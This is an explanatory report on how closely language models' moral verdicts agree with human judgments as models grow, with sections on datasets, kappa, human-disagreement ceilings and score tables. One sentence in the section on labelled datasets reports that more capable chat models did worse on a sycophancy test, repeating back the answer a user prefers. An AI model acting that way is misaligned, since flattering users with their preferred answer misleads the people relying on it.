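# Agreement between language model moral verdicts and human judgments across model scale

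## Models, scenarios and human verdicts

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer moral questions. Since about 2020, researchers have been giving these models scenarios that people have also judged, and measuring how well the models' verdicts match the human ones. A verdict is the final judgment on a scenario ("wrong" or "not wrong", a rating, or a choice between two options), apart from any reasons given for it. Much of this research is about whether the match gets closer as models get larger, and what a closer match would be evidence of.

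Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity*, took pairs of actions from Scruples, a collection of everyday moral situations, and asked four models which action in each pair was less ethical. In one pair, the actions were posting amateur work on a Reddit forum for pianists and being angry with a boyfriend for not trusting one's word about one's whereabouts. Paid annotators split 80 to 20, apparently with the majority judging the anger less ethical. (The paper labels the human shares "right" and "wrong" without naming the action, but its comment that GPT-4 excelled here implies that the majority chose the anger.) The three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters favored the piano post instead. Mistral 7B put 95% of its probability on it, Zephyr 7B 98% and Llama 3.1 8B 75%. GPT-4, whose size OpenAI does not disclose but which is almost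 certainly much larger, put 99.8% on the anger.

The large model gave the majority's verdict and the small ones did not, but it put 99.8% probability on that verdict, while only four in five people chose it. Senthilkumar and colleagues found that their large model put about 90% on one answer or the other whatever the scenario, and it came last of the four on a score that rewards a model for reproducing the split among annotators. This pair is only an illustration, since all four models departed widely from the annotators on many other pairs.

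### Where a model meets moral opinion

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It writes an answer by repeatedly picking a token and adding it to the text. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine which probabilities it assigns after a given text. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) tested models with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters.

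Researchers need some way of getting from those probabilities to a verdict. Senthilkumar and colleagues read off the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly, but many commercial models do not expose them. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, sampled answers instead. They put each scenario $x$ to a model in six forms (three phrasings, each with the two actions in either order), drew $M$ answers to each form, and used a fixed rule to match each answer to an action. The model's estimated preference for action $a$ under one form is then

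$$\hat p(a \mid x) = \frac{\text{number of answers that choose } a}{M}$$

and the average over the six forms is the figure they report. The averaging matters because some models switch action when only the phrasing changes.

Human moral opinion influences these probabilities in several ways. In pretraining, the longest stage, developers adjust the parameters so that the network predicts the next token in an enormous body of text. That text is full of people blaming, excusing and advising one another, and predicting it well takes some grasp of what people approve of, even though nobody has labelled anything as right or wrong. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises work in which researchers could read moral categories from a network's internal activity, and suggests on this basis that such categories can arise without explicit moral supervision. The training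 text may also contain the test scenarios and people's answers to them, a problem known as contamination.

In the next stage, instruction tuning, developers train the network further on examples of requests paired with good replies, so that it answers a question instead of continuing the text. Here moral opinion comes from whoever wrote the replies and decided what a good answer to a moral question looks like, including whether it takes a side. Takemoto preferred instruction-tuned models to untuned "base" models because base models often respond unreliably to conversational prompts. That choice is sensible, but it means his results describe networks that developers had already deliberately shaped to a considerable degree.

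In feedback training, people compare two answers to the same request, and developers train the model towards the kind these raters prefer, usually by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This trains in the raters' sense of what is cruel or preachy as well as what is helpful. The evidence that it raises agreement with human moral verdicts is mixed. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared two versions of GPT-3.5, of which only the later had RLHF. On 62 moral stories taken from psychology papers, agreement with people fell from 32.3% to 20.2%, while on stories about what caused an event it rose slightly. With so few moral stories, the error margins are about eight points either way and the two intervals overlap, so the fall may be noise.

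Some studies train the model on human verdicts before testing it on more of them. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) did this with several networks on ETHICS, their dataset of more than 130,000 scenarios. They gave GPT-3, by far the largest model in the study, at most a few dozen worked examples in its prompt, and it did worse on the ordinary test set than much smaller networks trained on the labels. The score of a model trained on labels mostly reflects how well it learns from them, so it is weaker evidence of the moral opinion the model had already picked up.

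### Size, generation and reasoning mode

In this report, "scale" means parameter count unless otherwise stated. Papers and press coverage often conflate it with model generation (successive releases in a developer's line) and reasoning mode (a setting in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers). Takemoto's 75 configurations vary in all three. Llama 3 at 8 and at 70 billion parameters differ in size, DeepSeek V3, V3.1 and V3.2 are successive versions, and some models appear both with and without extended reasoning.

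Newer models are not always larger. Developers can improve a network of the same size by training it for longer, on better text or with more feedback, and they can train a small network to copy the outputs of a big one. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so developers have a strong commercial reason to do this. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) may include an example. It reports that agreement with people rises from 78.5% for the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma to 85.9% for the 27-billion version. In GaMS, a Slovene-centred family built on Gemma, agreement stays flat, at 79.9% for the 12-billion version and 80.0% for the 27-billion version. But the paper's references date the documentation of the larger GaMS model to 2025 and that of the smaller one to 2026. If the dates reflect the order of release, improvements in the newer, smaller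 model could be masking a benefit of size.

Nie and colleagues credit size for the advantage of a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model over the smaller Curie, but the better score they cite comes from a GPT-3.5 version that also had instruction tuning. The sizes are uncertain too, because parameter counts for proprietary models are usually outsiders' estimates. Nie and colleagues put Curie at 6.7 billion parameters, while Hendrycks and colleagues put it at 13 billion.

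### Whose verdicts

The human judgments come from quite different groups of people, though most datasets use paid annotators. For the ETHICS scenarios on justice, duty and everyday morality, Hendrycks and colleagues had five workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, relabel each short scenario, and kept it only if at least four agreed. Machidon and colleagues assigned each of 500 scenarios to three annotators from a pool of five people with a broadly Central European background. Nie and colleagues collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each story.

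Survey samples are usually larger and come with some description of who answered. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) compared models with 282 people who had rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). On statements in favour of helping others impartially, even at a cost to oneself, people averaged 3.65. Llama 3 averaged 5.49 at 8 billion parameters and 4.01 at 70 billion, so the larger model was much closer to the human average. On statements that accept harm to some for a greater good, people averaged 3.31 and the larger Llama 2.02. The smaller model answered too inconsistently for its average to be meaningful. Four in five of the 282 people had attended college, though a Spanish-language survey of 15,420 people in ten Latin American countries produced similar averages.

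Online communities supply large numbers of verdicts, mainly through the Reddit forum AmItheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The voters are self-selected, and little is known about them. Scruples takes 32,000 anecdotes from this forum. ETHICS also takes its longer scenarios from there, but only uses posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement.

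Filters like that one change what a score means. ETHICS consists mostly of scenarios on which people hardly differ, but people often disagree about the stories in *MoCa*, and their disagreement limits the score any model can reach. This limit is called the human ceiling and is derived in the next section.

### From verdicts to a score

When several people judge a scenario, researchers usually summarize their judgments with the majority label, the verdict most of them gave. Machidon and colleagues treat it as a convenient point of comparison and explicitly not as moral truth. The agreement rate is the share of scenarios on which two sources, here a model and the majority label, have the same verdict. Many papers call this accuracy, but Nie and colleagues don't use that word, to avoid implying that more agreement is necessarily better.

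Agreement rates from different studies are hard to compare, partly because guessing earns different amounts in each. Kappa is a correction for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $p_e$ the rate that chance alone would produce, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose a model and a majority label cover 100 scenarios. The majority label is "wrong" for 80 of them and the model says "wrong" for 90. Both say "wrong" on 76 and both say "not wrong" on 6, so they agree on 82 and $p_o = 0.82$. If the model had handed out its 90 "wrong" verdicts at random, the two would both say "wrong" with probability $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$ and both say "not wrong" with probability $0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.02$, which makes $p_e = 0.74$. Then

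$$\kappa = \frac{0.82 - 0.74}{1 - 0.74} \approx 0.31.$$

An agreement rate of 82% is only two points higher than the 80% a model would have scored by always answering "wrong". If both sources had divided their verdicts evenly, $p_e$ would have been 0.5 and the same 82% would have given a kappa of 0.64. Results from real annotators are close to what the formula predicts. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reports that one pair of annotators agreed on 83% of labels, with a kappa of 0.66, and that another pair, judging which of two actions to take, agreed on 65%, with a kappa of 0.30.

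This version, for two raters, is Cohen's kappa. Fleiss' kappa measures the same thing for several raters, using the average agreement over all pairs of raters in place of $p_o$. Comparing kappas can be misleading, even within a single paper. Machidon and colleagues report 88.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.857 between their best model and the majority label, compared with 88.1% and 0.755 among the human annotators. The agreement rates are nearly equal, so the gap in kappa must come from $p_e$. The reported figures imply chance agreement of about 0.22 for the model and 0.51 for the humans. The most likely explanation is that the model's calculation pooled the labels of five different tasks, which makes chance agreement look rarer than it is. With $p_e$ at 0.51, the model's kappa would be about 0.77, roughly level with the humans.

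Ratings need other measures, such as correlation, which shows whether a model's ratings rise and fall with people's average ratings. Correlation ignores any constant offset, so a model that rated every act one point harsher than people do would still correlate perfectly. Other researchers compare sets of preferences. Takemoto estimates how strongly each of nine features of a dilemma, such as the age of the people at risk, sways a model's choice (the average marginal component effect, or AMCE), does the same for people, and takes the straight-line distance between the two sets of nine numbers. A smaller distance means closer agreement.

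### What is at stake

People already use language models to moderate content and draft advice, and engineers are studying them for use in vehicles and hospitals. Developers want to know whether models will give sounder moral verdicts as they improve in general or need separate work on this.

An older theoretical dispute concerns the orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong, then both at Oxford, defended in the early 2010s. It holds that in principle almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very capable system need not care about anything that people care about. Because this is a claim about what is possible, it leaves open what training on human text tends to produce. If models move towards human verdicts just by getting larger, a sceptic can argue that capability and human-like values go together in the systems people build, so the thesis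 has little practical force even if true. A defender can reply that giving the same verdicts as people does not show that a system shares their goals, since it could predict exactly what people condemn and still not be moved by it.

Not every study finds that agreement rises with scale. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, across all major providers, larger and more capable models were further from its human baseline. Its author calls the result preliminary, and it is based on few questions and one survey sample.

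Where agreement rises with scale, there are two possible explanations. Larger models may judge better, because they understand more of a situation and notice more of what matters morally in it, and so more often reach the same conclusions as thoughtful people. Or they may imitate better, because they have absorbed more of what people have written and so reproduce more accurately the opinions of the particular people who supplied the labels. The early studies aimed to predict human judgments, which fits the second explanation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recounts the criticism of Delphi, a model trained on a large bank of such judgments, when its makers presented it as a future source of moral judgment and not just a description of the data. Both explanations predict rising scores on scenarios that people have already judged in writing.

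## How human disagreement limits the score

When people disagree about a scenario, no verdict can match all of them, so a model's agreement rate with individual people has a limit below 100%. Scoring the model against majority labels raises the limit but doesn't remove it, because the majority often comes from only a few votes. If the public would divide 60 to 40 on a scenario, a vote among three random people would favour the less popular verdict about 35% of the time, and a model that always gave the more popular verdict would be marked wrong in those cases.

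Once scores reach the human ceiling, a larger model can judge better than a smaller one without scoring any higher. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, point out that even a human annotator would not score perfectly against majority labels, and that you can't tell whether a score is good or poor without knowing the ceiling for that task. The ceiling also depends on whether you measure how often two people agree, how often one person matches a majority, or how often a perfect predictor would match that majority. It is easy to compare a model's score on one of these measures with people's score on another.

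### Pairs, majorities and an ideal judge

Take a scenario with two possible verdicts, and let $e$ be the share of people who would give the less popular one. It runs from 0 (unanimity) to 0.5 (an even split). Two people picked at random disagree if one gives the popular verdict and the other doesn't, which can happen in two ways, so they agree with probability

$$a = 1 - 2e(1-e).$$

Now let three people vote. They split two to one with probability $3e(1-e)$ and otherwise all agree. In a split vote, two of the three match the majority. The average annotator therefore matches the majority of their own group of three with probability

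$$1 - 3e(1-e) + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 3e(1-e) = 1 - e(1-e) = \frac{1+a}{2}.$$

The result $(1+a)/2$ holds exactly for any set of scenarios with three two-way votes each, whatever the mix of easy and contested ones, because a unanimous vote has three agreeing pairs out of three and a split vote has one. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three annotators gave benchmark questions a two-way label, and all three agreed on 84% of the Danish set. Counting pairs this way gives a pairwise agreement of $0.84 + 0.16/3$, or about 0.89, which matches the reported figure.

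Annotators have an advantage when they are compared with a majority that they helped to form. A model has no vote, so the fair comparison is with a person whose own vote doesn't count (a "held-out" annotator). For this we first need the score of an ideal judge, one who always gives the popular verdict. The ideal judge misses the majority label only if at least two of the three annotators gave the unpopular verdict:

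$$J = 1 - 3e^2 + 2e^3.$$

A held-out annotator gives the popular verdict with probability $1-e$ and the other one with probability $e$, and so matches the majority of three other people with probability

$$H = (1-e)J + e(1-J).$$

For every $e$ between 0 and 0.5, $J$ is larger than $a$. An ideal judge can therefore agree with a majority label more often than two people agree with each other. Researchers have often assumed otherwise. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) was that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound for a classifier. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) cites a 2022 paper in which Richie, Grover and Tsui used simulations to reach the opposite conclusion.

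### Three leading models on 500 scenarios

Machidon and colleagues took 100 scenarios from each of the five parts of ETHICS and collected new verdicts on them. They chose short, clear scenarios whose answer seemed to depend on a moral consideration rather than on factual plausibility or a telltale word. Annotators gave one of two answers to each question, deciding whether an act was wrong, whether an excuse for neglecting a duty was reasonable, whether someone's expectation of certain treatment was reasonable, which of two outcomes was better, or whether a character showed a given trait. The models received matching instructions to take each scenario as stated and assume ordinary circumstances.

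The 88.1% given earlier for people is how often one person agreed with another, while the 88.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model, is how often it agreed with the majority. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88.7% and ChatGPT 5.2 scored 88.3%. By the formula above, the annotators matched their own majority $(1+0.881)/2$, or 94%, of the time.

To estimate how often a held-out annotator matches the majority, we assume that all 500 scenarios are equally hard and that each annotator departs from the popular verdict independently and at the same rate $e$. A pairwise agreement of 0.881 then implies $e \approx 0.064$, so a held-out annotator matches the majority 92.6% of the time and an ideal judge matches it 98.8% of the time. Under these assumptions, the best model scores almost four points below a held-out annotator and ten below an ideal judge. The sampling margin on a score from 500 scenarios is just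 under three points either way.

The scenarios are unlikely to be equally difficult, though. Suppose instead that people are unanimous on 76.2% of them and evenly divided on the rest. Pairwise agreement is again 88.1%, but now a held-out annotator and an ideal judge also score 88.1%, since nobody can predict a vote on an evenly divided scenario better than chance. On this assumption the three models have reached the ceiling, which a better model could exceed only by luck.

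Three votes per scenario are not enough to distinguish these cases, because in both, votes would be unanimous on 82% of scenarios and split on 18%. Measuring $H$ directly would take at least four annotators per scenario, so that one person's verdict could be compared with the majority verdict of three others.

Other assumptions could fail too. The three annotators came from a pool of five people with a similar background, so the derived figures describe agreement with people like them, not with people in general. One careless annotator would lower the pairwise figure and make the other two seem less reliable than they are. Annotators may also share a reading that outsiders would find odd. In one scenario, a seller claims he deserves good publicity from a customer because he sold him a nice truck. All three annotators found this reasonable, but the three proprietary models and both Gemma models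 did not. The calculation treats a unanimous vote as a clear-cut case, but three other people could plausibly vote differently.

### Estimating the ceiling from the votes

Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) estimated such a ceiling for moral judgments in *Scruples*. Their ceiling is the score expected of a judge who knows what share of people would give each verdict but not how the particular annotators voted. Since no one observes those shares, they assumed that the shares follow a Dirichlet distribution (a flexible model for proportions), fitted it to the recorded votes, and calculated the judge's average score. In simulations with three annotations per example, their estimate of the judge's accuracy was off by 1.1%.

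Lourie and colleagues estimated a macro F1 ceiling of 0.846 on pairs of actions, where people chose the less ethical of the two. Macro F1 combines misses and false alarms for each label and averages the results across labels. Human performance, measured with five extra annotations per pair, was 0.804. Their best model, a version of the 2019 network RoBERTa trained on the votes, scored 0.783, about two points below people and six below the ceiling. The gaps were much wider on whole Reddit anecdotes, where the ceiling was 0.707, human performance was 0.490 and the best model scored 0.305. Lourie and colleagues therefore regard human performance as too low a target on scenarios that divide people.

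A rough version of their calculation for the 500 ETHICS scenarios, assuming the two verdicts are equally common overall, gives about 94% for the ideal judge and 90% for a held-out annotator. If that is right, the three leading models are about level with a held-out annotator, allowing for sampling error, and have five or six points of measurable improvement left. This estimate is more credible than either extreme above, but it still depends on the assumed curve.

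Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a comparison that doesn't rely on an ideal judge. They set aside each annotator in turn and compare how well that person's verdicts and the model's verdicts match those of the remaining annotators. The model passes if it does as well as at least half of the annotators, after a statistical test and a small allowance for its lower cost.

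In the study by Machidon and colleagues, the average human figure in such a comparison is just the pairwise agreement, 88.1%. The model's figure is its average agreement with single annotators, which they don't report for final verdicts but which their numbers constrain. On a two-to-one split, a model that sides with the majority matches the label but only two-thirds of the annotators. If it sides with the minority, it misses the label but matches a third of them. Let $m$ be the model's agreement rate with the majority label and $s$ the share of split scenarios on which it sides with the majority. Since 17.85% of scenarios were split, its agreement with single annotators is

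$$m - 0.1785\cdot\frac{2s-1}{3}.$$

For Claude, $m$ is 0.889, and its estimated agreement with single annotators falls below 0.881 once $s$ exceeds about 57%. If Claude sided with the majority on 70% of the split scenarios, that agreement would be 0.865. A model that can partly predict which way opinion leans should get above 57%, unless the majority on split scenarios is effectively random. So Claude probably agrees with individual annotators slightly less often than they agree with one another, although 500 scenarios might be too few to detect the difference.

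The original test needs the same annotators on every scenario, as Omar and colleagues point out, and the three-from-five design doesn't meet that condition. Their version would work with this design. It replaces one human vote on each scenario with the model's and checks whether agreement within the panel falls by more than a set margin. They tried it with 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, and the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or in 95 with the best prompt for each model. A model that passes preserves what the annotators have in common, but it can still disagree badly with a smaller group among them.

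*Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) handles disagreement in a third way, for the related task of identifying which moral values a text expresses. It statistically models the disagreements in more than 250,000 annotations instead of treating one label as certainly correct. Leading language models did about as well as the top annotators on balanced accuracy. They missed fewer moral values than people did but raised slightly more false alarms. These results concern recognising moral language, so they bear only indirectly on verdicts.

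### What model size added

The size comparisons within the Gemma and GaMS families look different by domain than they do overall. The percentages measure agreement with the majority label, and each domain has about 100 scenarios.

| Domain | Gemma 12B | Gemma 27B | GaMS 12B | GaMS 27B | Claude | Gemini | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 91.0 | 92.0 | 80.0 | 88.0 | 91.0 | 94.0 | 93.0 |
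| Deontology | 81.6 | 88.8 | 80.6 | 73.5 | 93.9 | 88.8 | 87.8 |
| Justice | 81.0 | 73.0 | 76.0 | 73.0 | 82.0 | 88.0 | 85.0 |
| Utilitarianism | 50.5 | 87.9 | 77.8 | 78.8 | 91.9 | 87.9 | 91.9 |
| Virtue | 88.0 | 88.0 | 85.0 | 86.9 | 86.0 | 85.0 | 84.0 |
| Overall | 78.5 | 85.9 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 88.9 | 88.7 | 88.3 |

Gemma's overall gain of 7.4 points comes almost entirely from utilitarianism. Without that domain, both sizes average about 85.4%, because the larger model's gain on deontology roughly cancels its loss on justice. On utilitarian questions, the models had to choose the better of two options, so the smaller model's 50.5% is about chance level. It may have been unable to compare the outcomes, or it may have tended to choose the same letter, which would produce a similar score. Machidon and colleagues call the result a clear outlier. Either way, two models that differ mainly because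 one failed a single type of question are poor evidence of a trend with size.

GaMS's overall score is flat across sizes, but the larger version scores eight points higher on commonsense morality and seven points lower on deontology. These differences are hard to interpret because, with 100 scenarios per domain, the gap between two models has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Of all the size differences in the table, only Gemma's gain on utilitarianism is clearly larger than that.

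The justice scores may be low because the models are weak at justice, or because people disagree more about it, which would lower the highest score any model could reach. Machidon and colleagues give only an overall figure for human agreement on final verdicts, so their results don't show which explanation is right. Similarly, the two Gemma models scored 88% on virtue, above all three proprietary models, perhaps because 88% is close to the limit there and the remaining differences are due to chance.

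### Dilemmas on which people often disagree

DailyDilemmas is a collection of everyday conflicts with two courses of action, such as whether a teacher should report a close friend who bullies students. For *Moral Safety in LLMs*, three annotators judged 100 of these dilemmas after some rewriting. They chose an action from the description alone, then chose again after reading the consequences of each option. Reading the consequences raised Fleiss' kappa only slightly, from 0.32 to 0.36, and any two annotators agreed on 65% to 69% of dilemmas.

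Carelessness is unlikely to explain the disagreement about what to do. The same three people also marked which option was better for the person described in the dilemma, regardless of its moral merits, and their kappa on that question was 0.92.

The next table compares the two sets. It uses the first choice for DailyDilemmas, where pairwise agreement averaged 66%. Each range runs from the value if disagreement is concentrated in evenly divided scenarios to the value if all scenarios are equally hard. Figures marked "about" use the Dirichlet assumption.

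| Agreement of... | ETHICS subset | DailyDilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| two annotators with each other | 88% | 66% |
| an annotator with a majority that includes their vote | 94% | 83% |
| a held-out annotator with the majority of three others | 88–93%, about 90% | 66–71%, about 69% |
| an ideal judge with the majority of three | 88–99%, about 94% | 66–88%, about 81% |
| the tested models with the majority of three | 79–89% | 62–88% |

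On DailyDilemmas, most of the 14 models matched the majority on between 74% and 81% of the dilemmas. GPT-OSS 20B scored highest, at 88%, but it seems to have given a usable verdict on only about 60 dilemmas. A score of 80% on this set is a better result than Claude's 89% on the ETHICS scenarios, because 80% is well above a held-out person's score and may be at the ceiling, while 89% is probably no better than a held-out person's.

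Model size also has little room to make a visible difference here. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 74.7% and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion scored 81.0%, but Ministral, with 8 billion, also scored 81.0%. Each score has a margin of about eight points either way. If the ceiling is near 81%, even a model ten times larger than Llama 3.3 could show an advantage over it and Ministral only by answering many more dilemmas or if each dilemma had more annotators.

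Kappa's limit also varies by dataset because kappa depends on how evenly the labels are divided, as James (2026) discusses in *Counting on Consensus*. The ETHICS scenarios and the Danish questions mentioned above have nearly the same pairwise agreement, 88% and 89%, but Fleiss' kappa is 0.755 for the first and only 0.25 for the second. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case from a check on its edited scenarios, where one rater answered yes to all 100 items and the other to 98, which gave 98% agreement and a kappa of zero. A model's kappa is therefore only meaningful when compared with people's kappa on the same scenarios.

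### Better than any one person, worse than the crowd

A person's verdict partly reflects the community's opinion and partly that person's own history, mood or misreading. Averaging many people's verdicts cancels most of the personal part. A language model learns from many people's writing, so its verdicts may have little of the personal part. If so, it can predict the average better than individuals do, even with an imperfect grasp of the shared opinion.

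*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compares models with individual people at predicting average ratings of social norms, which are a milder matter than moral dilemmas. The ratings came from 555 Americans, who judged how appropriate an act is in a given place, such as laughing at a job interview, on a scale from 0 to 9. Each of the 555 scenarios had about 40 ratings. GPT-4.5 estimated the average rating with a mean error of 0.68 points, which was smaller than any participant's error. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were each more accurate than at least 96% of participants.

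The comparison somewhat favours the models, because researchers asked them to predict the average rating but asked participants for their own. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are largely reporting what they take the common norm to be. This is plausible for belching in church, but less so for a moral dilemma, where people who know they are in the minority may still think they are right.

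The average rating of a scenario has a typical standard error of 0.32, so the average from 40 new participants would differ from it by only about 0.36 points, roughly half of GPT-4.5's error. By the same figures, the average of six or seven people's ratings would match GPT-4.5's accuracy. The model also made some large mistakes that a group of people wouldn't. It rated reading in church at 2.73, while people rated it at 6.43, presumably because they thought of hymn books and scripture. All the models tended to err in the same direction on the same scenarios (their errors correlated at 0.29 to 0.60), so averaging several models would remove only part of the error.

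For averaged ratings like these, researchers usually find the ceiling by a split-half calculation. They divide the raters at random into two halves, average each half's ratings, and correlate the two sets of averages across all the items. If that correlation is $r$, then the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach with the average of all the raters is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2r}{1+r}}.$$

The fraction under the root estimates how much of the variation in the full averages is real and not noise. More raters mean less noise and a higher ceiling. For example, in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), which concerns how safe streets look in photographs, the ceiling is 0.37 with one rating per image, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty. The same model would appear far closer to human opinion in a study with twenty raters than in a study with one.

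Some studies use $r$ itself as the limit, which is too low. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026), which compares models with people's emotional reactions to images, reports that the halves correlate at 0.93 on average in one dataset and that its best model reaches 98% or more of the limit for joy, sadness and disgust. By the formula above, a perfect predictor could reach 0.98 on that dataset, so a model at 98% of the paper's limit has reached only about 93% of the correct one. The model's results for arousal, at 56% to 68% of the paper's limit, are well below either limit.

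## Accuracy on labelled ethics datasets

When Hendrycks and colleagues built the ETHICS dataset, they tried to leave out scenarios on which people disagree. They wanted cases that are clear under ordinary assumptions, so "I broke into a building" counts as wrong even though a firefighter might have a good reason to do it. People can score high on such a dataset, so better models have room to improve. Models have since made much of that improvement, but it is hard to say how much remains because people dispute some of the labels.

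### The five tasks

Workers on Mechanical Turk wrote most of the scenarios, and each domain has its own question.

| Domain | What the model decides | Example | Items in the ordinary test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | whether a reason for unequal treatment, or a claim to deserve something, is reasonable | deserving a new car from the boss for cleaning her house every day | 2,704 |
| Deontology | whether an excuse, or a duty attached to a role, is reasonable | refusing to walk a dog because the neighbours don't walk theirs | 3,596 |
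| Virtue | whether a character shows a given trait | keeping extra change from a clerk: dishonest? | 4,975 |
| Utilitarianism | which of two events is more pleasant | eating a sour apple, or a laundry pod | 4,808 |
| Commonsense | whether the narrator clearly did wrong | kicking one's dog | 3,885 |

Justice, deontology and the short commonsense items required agreement from four of five new annotators. Virtue required all three annotators to agree on a trait. For utilitarianism, seven people re-ranked the scenarios, and a simple majority was enough. The annotators were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain.

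Each domain also has a hard test set. To remove items that a model could answer from a telltale word, Hendrycks and colleagues repeatedly trained two small networks on most of the data, measured their errors on the rest, and kept the items with the largest errors. Networks also make large errors on items with wrong labels, so the hard set probably has more of those than the ordinary set. The paper describes an extra round of relabelling only for the ordinary set.

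In the justice, deontology and virtue tasks, each group contains four or five items that differ by a few words, and a model gets credit only if it answers the whole group correctly. Random guessing scores about 6% on justice and 50% on commonsense.

### Scores from 2020 to 2026

The table shows the first results, in percent on the ordinary test set, with the hard-set average in the last column. Every model except GPT-3 was trained on the labels.

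| Model (2020) | Justice | Deontology | Virtue | Utilitarianism | Commonsense | Average | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 6.3 | 6.3 | 8.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 24.2 | 24.2 |
| GPT-3 | 15.2 | 15.9 | 18.2 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 39.3 | 32.3 |
| BERT-base | 26.0 | 38.8 | 33.1 | 73.4 | 86.5 | 51.6 | 24.0 |
| BERT-large | 32.7 | 44.2 | 40.6 | 74.6 | 88.5 | 56.1 | 27.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 56.7 | 60.3 | 53.0 | 79.5 | 90.4 | 68.0 | 44.1 |
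| ALBERT-xxlarge | 59.9 | 64.1 | 64.1 | 81.9 | 85.1 | 71.0 | 47.9 |

BERT-large averaged 4.5 points higher than the smaller BERT. RoBERTa-large, which has the same architecture as BERT-large but was pretrained on about ten times as much text, averaged 12 points higher than BERT-large. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested GPT-3 at four sizes, from 2.7 billion to 175 billion parameters, and found that the average rose slowly with size.

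The newest scores come from Machidon and colleagues, whose three proprietary models, all from 2025, scored between 82% and 88% on justice. These figures count single items. To compare them with 2020, suppose a model judges each item correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others. It then gets a group of four right with probability $p^4$. ALBERT's 59.9% on justice corresponds to $p \approx 0.88$, and GPT-3's 15.2% to $p \approx 0.62$. (If errors cluster within groups, the true figures are lower.)

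On justice, ALBERT may already have been about as accurate per item in 2020 as the leading models of 2025. The comparison is rough because Machidon and colleagues used a selected subset, and ALBERT was trained on about 22,000 labelled justice items. Most of the visible progress is among models without such training, whose accuracy rose from about 62% for GPT-3 to 82% or more.

Larger and more generally capable models tend to score higher. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that chat models' ETHICS scores had an 82.2% correlation with general capability, measured by 12 benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics, and an 81.6% correlation with the computing power used in training. For comparison, the paper puts the correlation between maths scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests, at 81.5%. More capable models did worse on a test of sycophancy (repeating back the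 answer a user prefers). The paper suggests that ETHICS measures knowledge of what people call wrong, while the sycophancy test measures how a model tends to behave.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compares model sizes within the Llama 3 family. On two ETHICS domains in English, the F1 score rose from about 0.6 at 3 billion parameters to 0.87 at 70 billion. On a third domain, the smallest model scored 0.87 and the largest 0.88. In translation, a larger model sometimes scored much lower than a smaller one. On the third domain, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.27 in Hindi and 0.16 in Russian, while the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.74 and 0.87. Scores that low most likely mean that the model gave nearly the same answer every time or failed to follow the answer format, so they are weak evidence of its moral knowledge.

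Other scores are harder to compare with the series. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) uses only the short commonsense items and calculates accuracy only over those a model gives a definite answer to, which raises the score if models decline the difficult ones.

### How reliable the labels are

Hendrycks and colleagues had ten English speakers in India relabel each short commonsense test item and took the majority verdict, breaking ties at random. These verdicts matched the dataset's labels on 93.9% of items. The researchers suspected that many of the mismatches came from idioms and other misunderstandings, and few from cultural differences.

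The opinion of ten people is a fairly stable estimate of what their group thinks, so one person's carelessness can't explain much of the remaining 6%. The Indian workers misread those items or judged them differently, or the original labels were wrong. In each case, a model that improves from 94% to 97% does so by matching the original annotators on items where a competent panel of English speakers did not. That gain could come from a better grasp of American usage, so 93.9% is not a ceiling. But differences of two or three points in this range are small compared with the disagreement between the two panels, and they are weak evidence about moral judgment.

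The labels seem less reliable in other domains. In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), who trained as academic philosophers, relabelled 100 random items each from the deontology, utilitarianism and virtue sets. They disagreed with the label on 19% of the utilitarianism pairs, so they would have scored 81%, about the same as ALBERT in 2020. The margin of error on 100 items is about eight points either way, but a model that scores 90% on these pairs has probably learned to predict what the annotators found pleasant better than the two philosophers could. They also judged that 17% of the utilitarianism items and 8% of the deontology items needed more context to answer.

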